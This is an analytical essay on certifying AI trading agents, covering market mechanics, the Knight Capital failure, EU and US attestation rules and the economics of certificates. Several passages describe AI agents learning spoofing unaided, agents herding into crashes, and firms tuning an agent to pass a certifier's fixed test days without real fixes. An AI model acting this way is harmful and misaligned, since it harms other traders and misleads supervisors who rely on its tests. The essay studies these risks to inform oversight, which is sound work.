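# Certifying AI agents for automated financial trading

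## Automated trading and the agents now entering it

Automated trading is the use of software to choose and send orders in financial markets. For decades that software mostly followed rules written by programmers. A newer kind, the trading agent, decides by itself whether to trade, when, at what price or in what size, and sends the orders. Developers usually build these agents on machine learning or on a large language model.

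One proposed safeguard is certification, which would require an identified party to state that an agent meets a specified standard, either before it trades or for as long as it trades. The statement would be mainly for supervisors, the public authorities that oversee trading firms and markets, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). How useful it is to them depends on how these agents trade and how they go wrong.

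### Order books and market makers

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell one instrument. Each entry, called a limit order, is an offer to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price or better. It stays in the book until someone trades against it or its owner cancels it. An incoming order trades with the best price first and, among orders at the same price, with the one that arrived earliest. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), an experiment with groups of 15 AI agents, simulates a market that follows this rule and starts with 300-share orders at 99.50 and 100.

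The example starts with that book, with prices in dollars, and adds a market maker, a trader who offers to buy and to sell at the same time and hopes to earn the difference between the two prices, called the spread.

| Offer | Price | Shares waiting | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 100.00 | 300 | Other traders |
| Sell | 99.90 | 200 | Market maker |
| Buy | 99.60 | 200 | Market maker |
| Buy | 99.50 | 300 | Other traders |

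Someone now wants to sell 200 shares immediately and gets $99.60 a share from the market maker, ten cents more than the other traders were offering. A minute later a buyer takes 200 shares at $99.90 and saves ten cents a share. The market maker has earned 30 cents a share, or $60, and holds no shares.

The market maker can lose money in the minute between the two trades. If bad news arrives and the price drops to 98.00, the 200 shares bought at 99.60 have lost $320, which is more than the profit from five such rounds. Market makers therefore cancel and replace their orders all day, and most of those cancellations are honest. They also care who they trade with. Trading firms pay brokers for ordinary customers' orders partly because those orders seldom signal a wider price move, and The Information has suggested that orders from fast AI agents could be harder to profit from.

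### Four kinds of trading system

The market maker above could be a fixed-rule algorithm that quotes 15 cents either side of the midpoint and stops buying at 1,000 shares. The same inputs produce the same orders until someone edits the code.

A firm could instead fit a model to past data, say to forecast the price a minute ahead, then freeze it and replace it once a month. Nobody wrote the resulting rule down, so an examiner learns much less from reading the code. But the model's parameters don't change between replacements, and each replacement has a date.

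Other models keep learning while they trade. The usual technique is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective, which is to find the policy (the mapping from market situations to actions) with the highest expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor that usually makes later rewards count for less. In trading, the reward is often the return divided by volatility, which encourages the program to take smaller positions in volatile markets. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a market maker this way in simulated order books, where it chose order sizes and price levels while controlling its stock of shares. A firm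 could freeze such a policy before going live. Otherwise the system changes from day to day, with no release date to mark a new version.

An agent built on a language model works in a loop. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into perception, memory, reasoning and execution, and the outcome of each trade feeds into the next round. The agent's tools are programs the model can call, such as a price feed, a news search or an order-entry system. Its memory is a store of records it can look up later. FinMem, a research system that Aldridge and colleagues describe, puts daily news in a shallow layer of memory, quarterly reports in an intermediate layer and annual reports in a deep one. The agent's behaviour can change while the underlying model stays frozen, because the records in its memory change.

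The software around the model also matters a great deal. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of language-model agents that the researchers' own laboratory ran in cryptocurrency markets. Examining only the language model would have missed most of what they found. In the later fleet, where most accounts made simulated trades at live prices, users set a risk slider from 1 to 5, and each step up added about 0.4 to the agent's leverage, the ratio of a position's size to the money behind it. Median leverage was 5 in both calm and volatile markets. Agents that calculated before a trade how far the price could move against them before forced liquidation still chose the same position sizes. Because the agents' screen listed only the top three rising coins, they were about 1.75 times as likely to pick the third as the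 fourth.

Real systems mix the four kinds. *AI in Trading* (2026), published by the Financial Markets Standards Board, a private body of firms in wholesale markets, places AI and older statistical techniques on one spectrum and locates the risk more in the scope and complexity of the task than in the technique. That seems right for many harms, and the best-known trading failure of the past 15 years involved no AI.

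### Runaway orders: Knight Capital

A runaway trading system sends unwanted orders faster than people can stop it. This happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the causes.

The New York Stock Exchange was opening a new programme for retail orders that day, and Knight had written new code for its order router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the market. The new code reused an on/off marker that had once switched on a function named Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was filled, and did not retest the function. In the last days of July 2012, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's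 eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

When orders carrying the marker reached the eighth server, they activated Power Peg, which had no mechanism to stop sending orders. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling about 397 million shares, in roughly 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million. Other traders were also affected, as the prices of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

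Knight had several chances to stop this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails saying "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block an order. Its main monitoring tool did not raise alarms, so a person had to watch the screen and remember the limits. While the orders were still going out, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

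Two standard controls would have limited the damage. One is a gate, a pre-trade control that checks each order just before it reaches the market and can reject it. Knight had such checks upstream but no adequate ones at the router's exit. The other is a kill switch, which cancels a system's open orders and stops it from sending more. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks quoted prices from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without asking what else might send bad orders. Five months before the collapse, its chief executive signed the required annual certification of its controls, but the certification was defectively worded. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which governs these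 controls.

Designers of research agents may not have learned this lesson. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) rated 15 academic trading agents and found that none of their papers described a halt that bypasses the language model, and none of the seven code releases it audited enforced a loss limit outside the model. These agents are prototypes, and a broker would presumably add its own controls, but a halt that has to go through the language model depends on the component that may have failed.

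### Manipulation, collusion and selling together

Spoofing means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders that one intends to cancel. The market maker in the earlier example has just bought 200 shares at 99.60 and wants to sell them at 99.90, but no buyer comes. It places an order to buy 5,000 shares at 99.50, behind the 300 already queued there, so the order is unlikely to trade within a few seconds. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand and expect the price to rise, and one of them pays 99.90. The market maker then cancels the order for 5,000 shares.

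An honest market maker also sends every message in that sequence. The manipulator differs in intent and in the pattern of messages over time. FMSB describes how a program trained to maximise the quality of its trades might learn, unaided, that large, quickly cancelled orders on the opposite side of the book help its real orders to trade. A reward based on returns does not discourage this unless the designer adds a penalty or a control. FMSB presents the scenario as a conceptual possibility and reports no actual case.

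Wash trading is trading with oneself. If a broker runs two agents and one sells shares to the other, the market records a trade and a price even though the shares still have the same owner. This makes the stock look more actively traded than it is. Two agents that share an owner but cannot see each other's orders could do this by accident.

Tacit collusion needs at least two firms. If competing market makers all keep their quotes at 99.50 and 100, customers pay a spread of 50 cents, when competition might have narrowed it to 30. Learning programs could reach this outcome without communicating.

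The last harm is simultaneous selling, or market makers all withdrawing at once. In FMSB's example, two large firms use learning agents to make markets in the same corporate bonds. If the agents have a similar structure and read the same signal, both may pull their quotes at the same moment, even though each may look sensible on its own. The price then moves sharply because nobody is left to trade with. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that, in a simulated market, a few hundred agents imitating the decisions of three language models caused and amplified sudden crashes, which the exchange's trading pause failed to catch.

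There is some evidence from live trading that agents move together. Barton and colleagues' first fleet had 3,505 accounts, all running on the same language model, which traded customers' real money for three weeks. On 1 March 2026, nearly 45% of the active accounts bought the same token within one hour. The paper also reports 3,878 "sell cascades", but only ten accounts need to sell within ten minutes to count as one. Three weeks contain 3,024 separate ten-minute windows, so the paper's total must include overlapping windows or count each token separately. Over 90% of trades also fell in five-minute periods with both buying and selling. I would put more weight on the buying rush, though it took place in a contest among 12 joke cryptocurrencies. The organisers regularly eliminated the weakest, which encourages crowding in a way that the stock market does not.

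### Where agents trade in late 2026

Agents that place their own orders have reached ordinary customers sooner than professional trading desks. On 27 May 2026 the American broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect AI agents of their choice, at first for shares only. The agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money in it, and the customer can disconnect it with one tap. Robinhood states in its terms that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents.

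Robinhood (2026) reports that customers had opened over 150,000 such accounts by late September. That is a little over half a percent of its roughly 27 million funded customers, a figure from Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026). Robinhood then announced agents inside its own app, which offer a choice of models from several AI companies and require manual approval of each trade by default. Public, SoFi and Coinbase launched their own products between March and June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). On 23 June, seven Democratic members of Congress sent the SEC 13 questions, including when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser.

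FMSB wrote in February 2026 that AI in wholesale markets, by contrast, is mostly used in small modules of larger systems, for instance to forecast prices or recommend a venue (an exchange or other organised market). Humans supervise those systems, independent controls sit between the models and the market, and as far as FMSB understood, generative AI was not placing trades directly. This account comes from practitioners at FMSB's member firms, who have some interest in showing that existing controls are enough. It also doesn't cover retail or crypto trading, where Barton and colleagues' first fleet went live that same month.

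Later reports from institutions mostly fit this pattern. Man Group, an investment manager, has an agent that generates, codes and backtests trading ideas, according to the CFA Institute. This work is research and does not include sending orders. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of the firms had generative AI in production in November. The same month, institutional traders called agentic traders "a long way off" because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026).

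These people are predicting that their own jobs will survive. The head of a crypto analytics company, interviewed in *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026), predicts the opposite, that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028, but he is hardly neutral either. A trustworthy certificate might remove obstacles such as the fear of rogue agents, though it could do nothing for human relationships.

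### An example: a broker's market-making agent

A hypothetical mid-sized broker makes markets in the shares of 40 medium-sized companies on two venues and wants to hand the work to an agent built on a language model. It cannot afford to train a model, so it buys access to one from an AI company, which hosts the model and updates it on its own schedule. The broker writes the agent's instructions and connects it to a price feed, a news search, a record of the broker's current positions and an order-entry system. It also gives the agent a memory, where the agent keeps notes on each day's trading.

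A language model is too slow to respond to every change in the order book. FMSB cites this delay as a reason one currency dealer in its case studies keeps language models several steps away from the market. In the broker's design, the model therefore sets a plan once a minute (how wide to quote, in what size, which shares to leave alone), and a conventional program posts and cancels the orders. For example, if the model reads that a company's largest customer has gone bankrupt, it might widen the quotes from 99.60 and 99.90 to 99.30 and 100.20 and halve their size. The program then replaces the old orders within a second, and no human approves the change. A gate checks every order against limits on price, size and total position, and a trader on the desk has a kill switch.

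The broker can read and test its own instructions, tools, quoting program and gate, but it knows the language model only from the model's answers and what the AI company chooses to publish.

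## What a certificate is and when it tells a supervisor something

A certificate is a statement by an identified party that a defined system or process met a stated standard at a stated time. If the hypothetical broker told its supervisor only that "our market-making agent has a certificate", the supervisor would have to ask who attests to it, what it covers, which standard was applied, whom it is for, and what consequence it has.

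### Five questions

Experts disagree about who can certify. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, define certification as a determination "by an independent body" that a system complies with regulations, and they expect a regulator to do the reviewing in most cases. The international vocabulary for testing and inspection, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), reserves the word for attestations by third parties, who are independent of the provider and have no user's interest in the product. It calls a firm's statement about itself a "declaration", and it has no term for attestations by second parties, which include a regulator acting for the public. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, allow firms to certify themselves. This broader usage suits trading, where rules already use the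 word for statements that a firm's own chief executive signs, as Knight's did, but it means that a certificate must name who issued it.

A certificate could cover the language model, the whole agent with its instructions and memory, the gate, or the procedure staff use to approve changes. A certificate for the language model alone would leave out the surrounding software, which explained most of what Barton and colleagues found in their fleets.

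The **standard** must be one an agent can fail, such as "cancels all open orders within one second of a halt command" rather than "trustworthy". *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) warns that general guidance, such as the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, does not certify any particular trading agent. Some official documents on models do not apply to these agents, such as the Federal Reserve's 2026 letter on model risk at banks, which excludes generative and agentic AI.

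Who a certificate is for matters because customers and supervisors want to know different things. A Robinhood customer mainly wants to know whether an agent will lose her money. A supervisor also cares about the traders on the other side, because an agent that spoofs successfully might please its owner while harming them.

The **consequence** of a certificate can range from a badge on a website to permission to trade. ISO/IEC notes that an attestation gives no legal guarantee by itself, so the consequence has to come from a law or contract. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models one such arrangement for AI agents that operate people's online accounts. A platform can't turn away a certified agent merely because it is automated, but can refuse an uncertified one. In this model, the certificate shifts power from the platform to the user, whether or not it improves safety.

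The same questions separate a certificate from its neighbours.

| Instrument | Who speaks | About what | Against which standard | For whom | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | A named certifier | A defined agent or process on a given date | Stated requirements | Supervisor, venue or customers | Whatever a law or contract attaches |
| Licence | The supervisor | The firm | Conditions for running the business | The public | The firm may operate |
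| Registration | The firm | An algorithm's identity and owner | A complete entry | Supervisor or venue | Others can trace its orders |
| Self-assessment | The firm | Its own systems | A checklist | Mainly its own managers | The firm repairs what it finds |
| Audit | An internal or outside auditor | Evidence about a system or firm | Criteria fixed beforehand | Whoever ordered it | Findings, good or bad |
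| Monitoring | Firm, venue or supervisor | Behaviour as it happens | Alarm thresholds | Staff who can step in | An alert or a halt |

Self-assessments, audits and certificates can overlap. A self-assessment becomes a self-issued certificate when a named person signs the result for outsiders. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but it can also end in a report that the agent failed.

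Audits also differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels for audits of leading AI companies, ranging from lower levels where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides to a highest level where the auditor can rule out material deception. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. A supervisor would want to know how much the certifier of a trading agent took on trust, because a certifier that only read the broker's paperwork could issue a certificate with the same wording as one that ran the broker's agent.

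Unlike all of these, monitoring starts only once the agent is trading, but it can catch behaviour that nobody thought to test. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes combining software controls beside each model, controls across the firm, agents run by the regulator to watch the whole sector, and independent audits. It argues that existing model-risk frameworks are designed for static algorithms that are validated once, while newer trading systems may keep learning.

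### Why a trading system counts as safety-critical

Fisher and colleagues ask how regulators could certify machines that make their own decisions. Autonomous trading is one of their seven cases, alongside robot vacuum cleaners, drones and driverless trains. They call an action safety-critical if its failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or environmental damage. They consider trading systems safety-critical because of the disruption they have caused in financial markets. They rate the potential harm from these systems as high, level with self-driving cars and a step below trains. They rate existing regulation of trading systems as low to medium, compared with high for trains.

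The comparison with cars is a little loose, because a crash destroys the car, whereas most of the $460 million that Knight lost presumably went to other traders. The better reason for the classification is damage to the market itself, such as the jump in the prices of 37 stocks that morning for reasons unrelated to the companies.

Their concerns include software errors, manipulative strategies, the need for a kill switch, herd trading and market fragility. A certifier could look for the first three in a single agent, but herding involves several agents.

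Fisher and colleagues also explain why the usual method of certification fits such systems badly. It assumes that engineers can complete a finite list of hazards beforehand and that the list won't change during the system's life. A program that learns can acquire new behaviour, and with it hazards that were not on the list. Trading adds another difficulty because an agent's surroundings include other firms' secret systems. Engineers can prove that some feedback systems remain stable, but Fisher and colleagues consider such proofs of little value here without a precise model of the market. Testing is possible, but it can't rule out a runaway feedback loop.

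Part of their assessment is out of date. In 2020 they rated trading systems' decisions as simple and did not expect the systems to reason about unusual situations, because trading is too fast. The broker's agent can do this because its language model delegates the fast work to a conventional program. A certifier today therefore has more to examine than one certifying the systems they described.

### The argument from hidden quality

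The economic case for certification is that a firm knows things about its agent that outsiders don't. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses the example of second-hand cars to show how much such a gap can damage a market.

In a version with dollars, owners value their cars at anywhere from $0 to $20,000, evenly spread, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. Every sale would therefore benefit both sides. But buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so all cars sell at one price. At $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody pays $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the best remaining cars leave the market, and the average car is then worth only $5,625 to a buyer. At any price p up to $20,000, the average car on offer is worth p/2 to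 its owner and 0.75p to a buyer, so no car sells.

Akerlof lists institutions that counteract this, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Writing about schools, he adds that whoever certifies quality "must be credible".

Cihon and colleagues apply the argument to AI and distinguish two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can discover a "credence" attribute only through repeated observation, and a "Potemkin" attribute only with inside information. How often the broker's agent cancels large orders is a credence attribute, because months of order records would reveal it. Whether anybody tested the kill switch before launch is a Potemkin attribute, and a certificate is more informative about attributes of this kind.

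The argument rests on four premises, and trading meets them unevenly.

In Akerlof's model of the used-car market, sellers know more than buyers because they have driven the cars. A broker about to launch an agent has no such experience with it. The AI company knows more about the language model than the broker does, but less about trading. A trading venue sees orders from many firms, so it might notice a pattern between two agents that neither owner could see. Nobody yet knows some of what a supervisor needs to know, but certification can still help because it makes somebody run the tests.

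**Outsiders can't find out for themselves.** This is true of a Robinhood customer but much less true of a supervisor, which can demand records, question staff and impose fines. The supervisor mainly lacks time and expertise. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point about AI companies, where many important details are confidential and take an expert to interpret. A certificate would save the supervisor work that it could do itself with enough staff.

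In Akerlof's used-car market, buyers who can't tell good cars from bad won't pay what a good car is worth, so owners of good cars stop selling and the market shrinks. But someone who sells 200 shares through an order book usually doesn't know what sort of program is buying them, so an unsafe agent finds counterparties as easily as a safe one. The closest parallel to the car market would be a supervisor that can't tell safe agents from unsafe ones and therefore restricts them all, including those run by careful firms.

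A stronger reason to intervene, which Zhang and Xu point out, is that an agent's provider does not bear all the harm the agent does to others, and so invests too little in safety. This would be true even if everyone knew exactly how safe each agent was. Information alone therefore doesn't solve the problem, and the certificate needs a consequence that leaves unsafe firms worse off.

**The certifier can measure what matters.** Cihon and colleagues describe two ways this condition can fail. The certificate may be false because the agent doesn't meet the standard, or the agent may meet a standard that does little for the goal, as when a limit on order size doesn't prevent collusion. In 2021 they wrote that methods for assessing AI safety and security were still being developed.

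Studies of ISO 14001, an older certification scheme for environmental management, are more encouraging. They found that certified companies were more likely to have the required practices, and that companies with those practices performed better. These correlations don't show that certification improves companies, since well-run companies may be more likely to apply. That matters less to a supervisor who only wants to know which companies are well run.

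### What a pass is worth

Let u be the share of agents that are unsafe, meaning that they would do serious harm in real trading. Let s be the share of safe agents that pass the test and f the false pass rate, the share of unsafe agents that would obtain the certificate anyway. The share of certified agents that are unsafe is then

uf / (uf + (1 − u)s)

This is smaller than u only when f is smaller than s. So a certificate is informative only if unsafe agents pass less often than safe ones. Edelman (2009) derived the same condition for trust seals on websites in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*.

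In a hypothetical group of 1,000 agents, 10% are unsafe, and 98% of the safe agents pass a test. The test's false pass rate starts at 40% and later rises to 80%.

| Group | Safe agents | Unsafe agents | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Certified, false pass rate 40% | 882 | 40 | 4.3% |
| Refused, false pass rate 40% | 18 | 60 | 77% |
| Certified, false pass rate 80% | 882 | 80 | 8.3% |
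| Refused, false pass rate 80% | 18 | 20 | 53% |

With the better test, 4.3% of certified agents are unsafe, compared with 10% of the original 1,000 agents. This result depends heavily on the share of applicants that are unsafe. If 30% of applicants were unsafe, the same test would leave 14.9% of certified agents unsafe, which is higher than the rate among the original 1,000 before testing.

Edelman found that a real certificate, TRUSTe's privacy seal, failed the condition. He compared sites carrying the seal with about half a million other popular sites. He measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a new e-mail address, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Of the certified sites, 94.6% were trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of the uncertified ones. For a stricter seal, BBBOnLine,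 the figure was 99%, but only 287 of the sites had it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, but that was not significant either.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's finding when an earlier version circulated. It replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it was certified. The dispute is partly about what the seal covered, since TRUSTe certified privacy practices and SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. But the 12% failure rate doesn't rebut his finding, because a certifier could refuse 12% of applicants at random and its certificate would carry no information.

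The required changes are a better defence of certification, because they might reduce the share of unsafe agents, which the formula treats as fixed. If firms repaired half of the 100 unsafe agents before applying, only 2.1% of certified agents would be unsafe at a false pass rate of 40%.

### When firms prepare for the test

Firms can also prepare for certification without fixing their agents. Suppose the broker learns that the certifier always replays the same ten trading days. It could adjust the agent's instructions until the agent behaves well on those days, without changing its behaviour on any other day. If enough firms did this, the false pass rate might rise from 40% to 80%, which would raise the share of certified agents that are unsafe from 4.3% to 8.3% with no visible change in the certificates.

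Economists have studied how to test people who can fake good results. In Cetemen and Dilmé's *Dynamic Test Design* (2026), an employer tests a worker on probation, and a bad worker can spend resources to imitate a good one. The need to deter imitation limits how intensively the employer can test, so a certifier can't assume that a more intensive test will always reveal more. A tester can also raise the pass mark. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) describes a result by Perez-Richet and Skreta in which the best test demands more than the quality the tester needs, because applicants can falsify its inputs. As a result, even honest applicants who are good enough have to make an extra effort to pass.

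Cihon and colleagues recommend that assessors collect their own evidence and keep assessing after the certificate is issued. For the broker, that evidence could be days of market data it has never seen.

### What the supervisor does differently

Even an informative certificate is useful to a supervisor only if it changes what the supervisor does. Suppose an inspection costs $50,000 and always finds the fault in an unsafe agent, and that an unsafe agent left uninspected does $1 million of harm. An inspection is then worth paying for if the chance that the agent is unsafe exceeds 5%. These amounts, like the pass rates, are invented.

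Without certificates, every agent has a 10% chance of being unsafe, so the supervisor inspects all 1,000 and spends $50 million. With a false pass rate of 40%, a certified agent's chance of being unsafe falls below the 5% threshold for inspection. The supervisor then inspects only the 78 refused agents, for $3.9 million, and accepts $40 million of harm from the 40 unsafe agents it doesn't inspect. The total is $43.9 million, a saving of $6.1 million before the cost of certification.

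With a false pass rate of 80%, the certificate is still informative, but certified agents, at 8.3%, remain above the line for inspection. The supervisor should inspect all of them, as it would have done without the certificate, so the certificate has no value to it. Certified agents fall below the line only when the false pass rate is below about 46%. A supervisor who doesn't know whether the test meets that condition can't tell whether it can skip any inspections.

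A compulsory certificate works differently because it keeps refused agents out of the market. In the example, it would exclude 60 unsafe agents and 18 safe ones at the lower false pass rate, but only 20 unsafe agents and the same 18 safe ones at the higher rate.

### False reassurance

False reassurance occurs when a supervisor relaxes more than the certificate justifies. Suppose the supervisor believes the false pass rate is 40%, but firms have pushed it up to 80%. The supervisor inspects only the 38 refused agents, for $1.9 million, while 80 unsafe agents do $80 million of harm. The total is $81.9 million, compared with the $50 million the supervisor would have spent without certificates. An informative certificate can therefore leave the market worse off than having no certificate at all.

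Supervisors do relax when firms are certified. In 1999, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed private seals such as TRUSTe's and BBBOnLine's as an alternative to comprehensive rules on online privacy. Edelman's results suggest that the FTC's confidence in TRUSTe's seal was misplaced, at least by 2006. His historical data show no untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's 61 members in July 1998 and 3.4% among 1,554 in January 2006, though he had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. If people learn slowly, untrustworthy sites that join later can benefit from the credibility that early members gave the seal.

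A closer parallel comes from workplace safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs a programme that recognises worksites with exemplary safety systems and exempts them from its programmed inspections (U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, 2014). Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient* reports the inspector general's finding that 13% of participants kept their status despite above-average injury rates or citations for safety violations. OSHA's policy let sites with above-average injury rates stay in the programme for up to six years. Earlier, the GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the files of 30 participating sites where workers died between January 2003 and August 2008. It found no record of any action by the programme's regional staff, although one site had seven serious violations related to a death.

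Even so, the status probably did indicate a safer worksite, because far more than 13% of ordinary worksites would presumably have above-average injury rates or citations. OSHA's mistake was to keep treating sites as exemplary despite signs in its own records that they weren't.

Relaxing scrutiny can also be reasonable. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that US regulators moved enforcement effort away from firms that reported their own violations. The working paper for the same study reports that self-policing facilities had fewer toxic pollution incidents on average, and that regulators scrutinised them less. Both effects appeared among facilities with clean records, but the study found no evidence of either among those with worse histories. The regulators seem to have reduced scrutiny of roughly the right facilities, perhaps because they looked at each facility's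 record as well as its promise to police itself.

People inside the firm, including the trader with the kill switch, could relax too. Medical researchers have studied a similar reaction to clear test results. In *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal*, people later diagnosed with bowel cancer recalled treating an earlier negative result as "an all clear". The study included only such people, so it can't show how common the reaction is. *Patient and Healthcare Provider Barriers in the LDCT Lung Cancer Screening Continuum* cites studies in which up to half of patients felt less motivated to quit smoking after a lung scan, but reports that most evidence from large randomised trials suggests the opposite.

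A supervisor can guard against false reassurance by continuing to inspect some certified agents at random. In the example, the supervisor would find about 13 unsafe agents in 300 such inspections if the false pass rate is 40% and about 25 if it is 80%, a difference that is usually large enough to tell the two rates apart. The inspections would cost $15 million, but at the lower rate they would prevent about $13 million of harm. The net cost of about $2 million is a third of what the supervisor gained by trusting the certificate.

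## What trading rules already make firms attest

Trading firms in the European Union, the United States and India already have to vouch for their algorithms or for the controls around them. Regulators mostly wrote these rules with conventional software in mind, but the rules apply whatever technique produces the orders, so they also cover agents built on language models. The rules also have a track record, which no certificate designed for trading agents has yet.

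The four main attestations give different answers to the five questions a supervisor would ask about a certificate.

| Question | EU self-assessment | EU certificate to venues | US annual certification | Indian registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who attests? | The firm's risk managers and senior management | The firm | The broker's chief executive | The exchange, using what the broker submits |
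| What does it cover? | All the firm's algorithms, strategies and controls | Each algorithm, before launch or a substantial update | The broker's risk controls and procedures | Each algorithm offered to retail customers |
| Which standard? | The EU's rules for firms | Tested to avoid disorderly trading | The SEC's market access rule | The exchange's own procedure |
| For whom? | Senior management and the supervisor | The venue | The broker's files, open to SEC examiners | Exchange, brokers and customers |
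| What consequence? | None directly, but supervisors can act on it | No certificate, no trading | Penalties if it is missing or defective | No registration, no offer to customers |

### Europe's self-assessment and venue certificate

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues, has applied since January 2018. RTS 6 sets out the detailed technical rules for firms that trade by algorithm, and RTS 7 does the same for venues.

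The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the national supervisors. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains that these rules cover any trading in which software determines whether to place an order, or its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader approves each order before it leaves the firm. The hypothetical broker therefore couldn't avoid the rules by having someone click "approve" on each of the agent's plans. The rules also cover its language model, even though a conventional program posts the orders, because ESMA includes machine-learning systems that influence an order's details without executing it. They wouldn't cover a model that only alerted a trader to an opportunity, as long as the trader then placed the order by hand.

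Before launching an algorithm, a firm must check that it works with the venue's systems and test its behaviour away from live trading. A designated senior manager authorises the launch, and the firm sets limits in advance on things such as order sizes, positions and the number of venues. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, an interview study, summarises these duties, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. Firms must also show that their systems can process twice their busiest volume of the previous six months. For the broker, that would test whether the quoting program and the gate keep up on a hectic day, but not whether the language model makes sensible plans that day.

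Once a year, the firm must assess and validate its algorithms, governance, business continuity plans and overall compliance. The risk managers are responsible for the resulting report, internal auditors review it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. ESMA expects the firm to go through RTS 6 article by article and state, with reasons, whether it considers itself compliant. The British study describes an earlier ESMA consultation in which many practitioners complained that a lack of guidance led to reports of questionable use to supervisors. They also opposed a template because they feared it would encourage box-ticking.

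RTS 7 requires something closer to a certificate for an individual agent. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must certify to the trading venue that it has tested the algorithm to avoid creating or contributing to disorderly trading, and explain how it did the testing.

The main complaint is that no common standard defines a sufficient test. In A-Team Insight's *Algo Certification in Electronic Financial Markets under MiFID II*, Nick Idelson, co-chair of an algorithmic trading working group at the industry standards body FIX, says many venues have simply relied on checkboxes on their websites. He says most firms backtest their algorithms, which means replaying past market data. In a replay, the other traders can't respond. If the broker's agent sells 5,000 shares, the recorded buyers and sellers still trade exactly as they did that day, so the test can't reveal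 two algorithms that each sell because the other is selling. Idelson wants firms to use simulated markets in which algorithms react to one another.

FIX has published a standard format for the certificate, called EP292. It has a compulsory field for the testing method and optional fields for measurements, such as how close the algorithm came to failing. The format would help a venue compare certificates, but it has no pass mark, and two firms could complete it after tests of very different difficulty. There is no agreed definition of failure either. Participants in ESMA's consultation did not want ESMA to define "disorderly trading conditions", because markets and trading styles differ so much. Idelson is also technical director of a trading technology company, so he may benefit if firms have to test more.

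### How firms comply in practice

The British study is based on interviews with 19 practitioners in spring and summer 2021, including 13 senior people at investment firms and three regulators. One compliance professional thought very few people outside the trading desk and the developers could explain in basic terms what each algorithm did. Another interviewee, who had worked in algorithmic compliance for much of their career, admitted they could not read code. A third described a firm that hired consultants a month before the rules took effect and asked for the minimum. When staff like these sign a self-assessment, they are largely passing on what the programmers told them.

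Several other interviewees said that their firms ran demanding checks on an algorithm before launch, and one firm's tests went well beyond what the venues asked for. Nobody could recall an incident caused by a failure of those checks. The study concludes that most of the firms had made their best efforts. But the interviewees were found through a professional network, and people at careless firms were probably less willing to talk.

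Software from outside suppliers causes particular trouble. The study recounts earlier research by Coombs, which found that some small firms openly broke Germany's 2013 law on high-frequency trading because they didn't understand algorithms that other companies had developed. That law inspired much of RTS 6.

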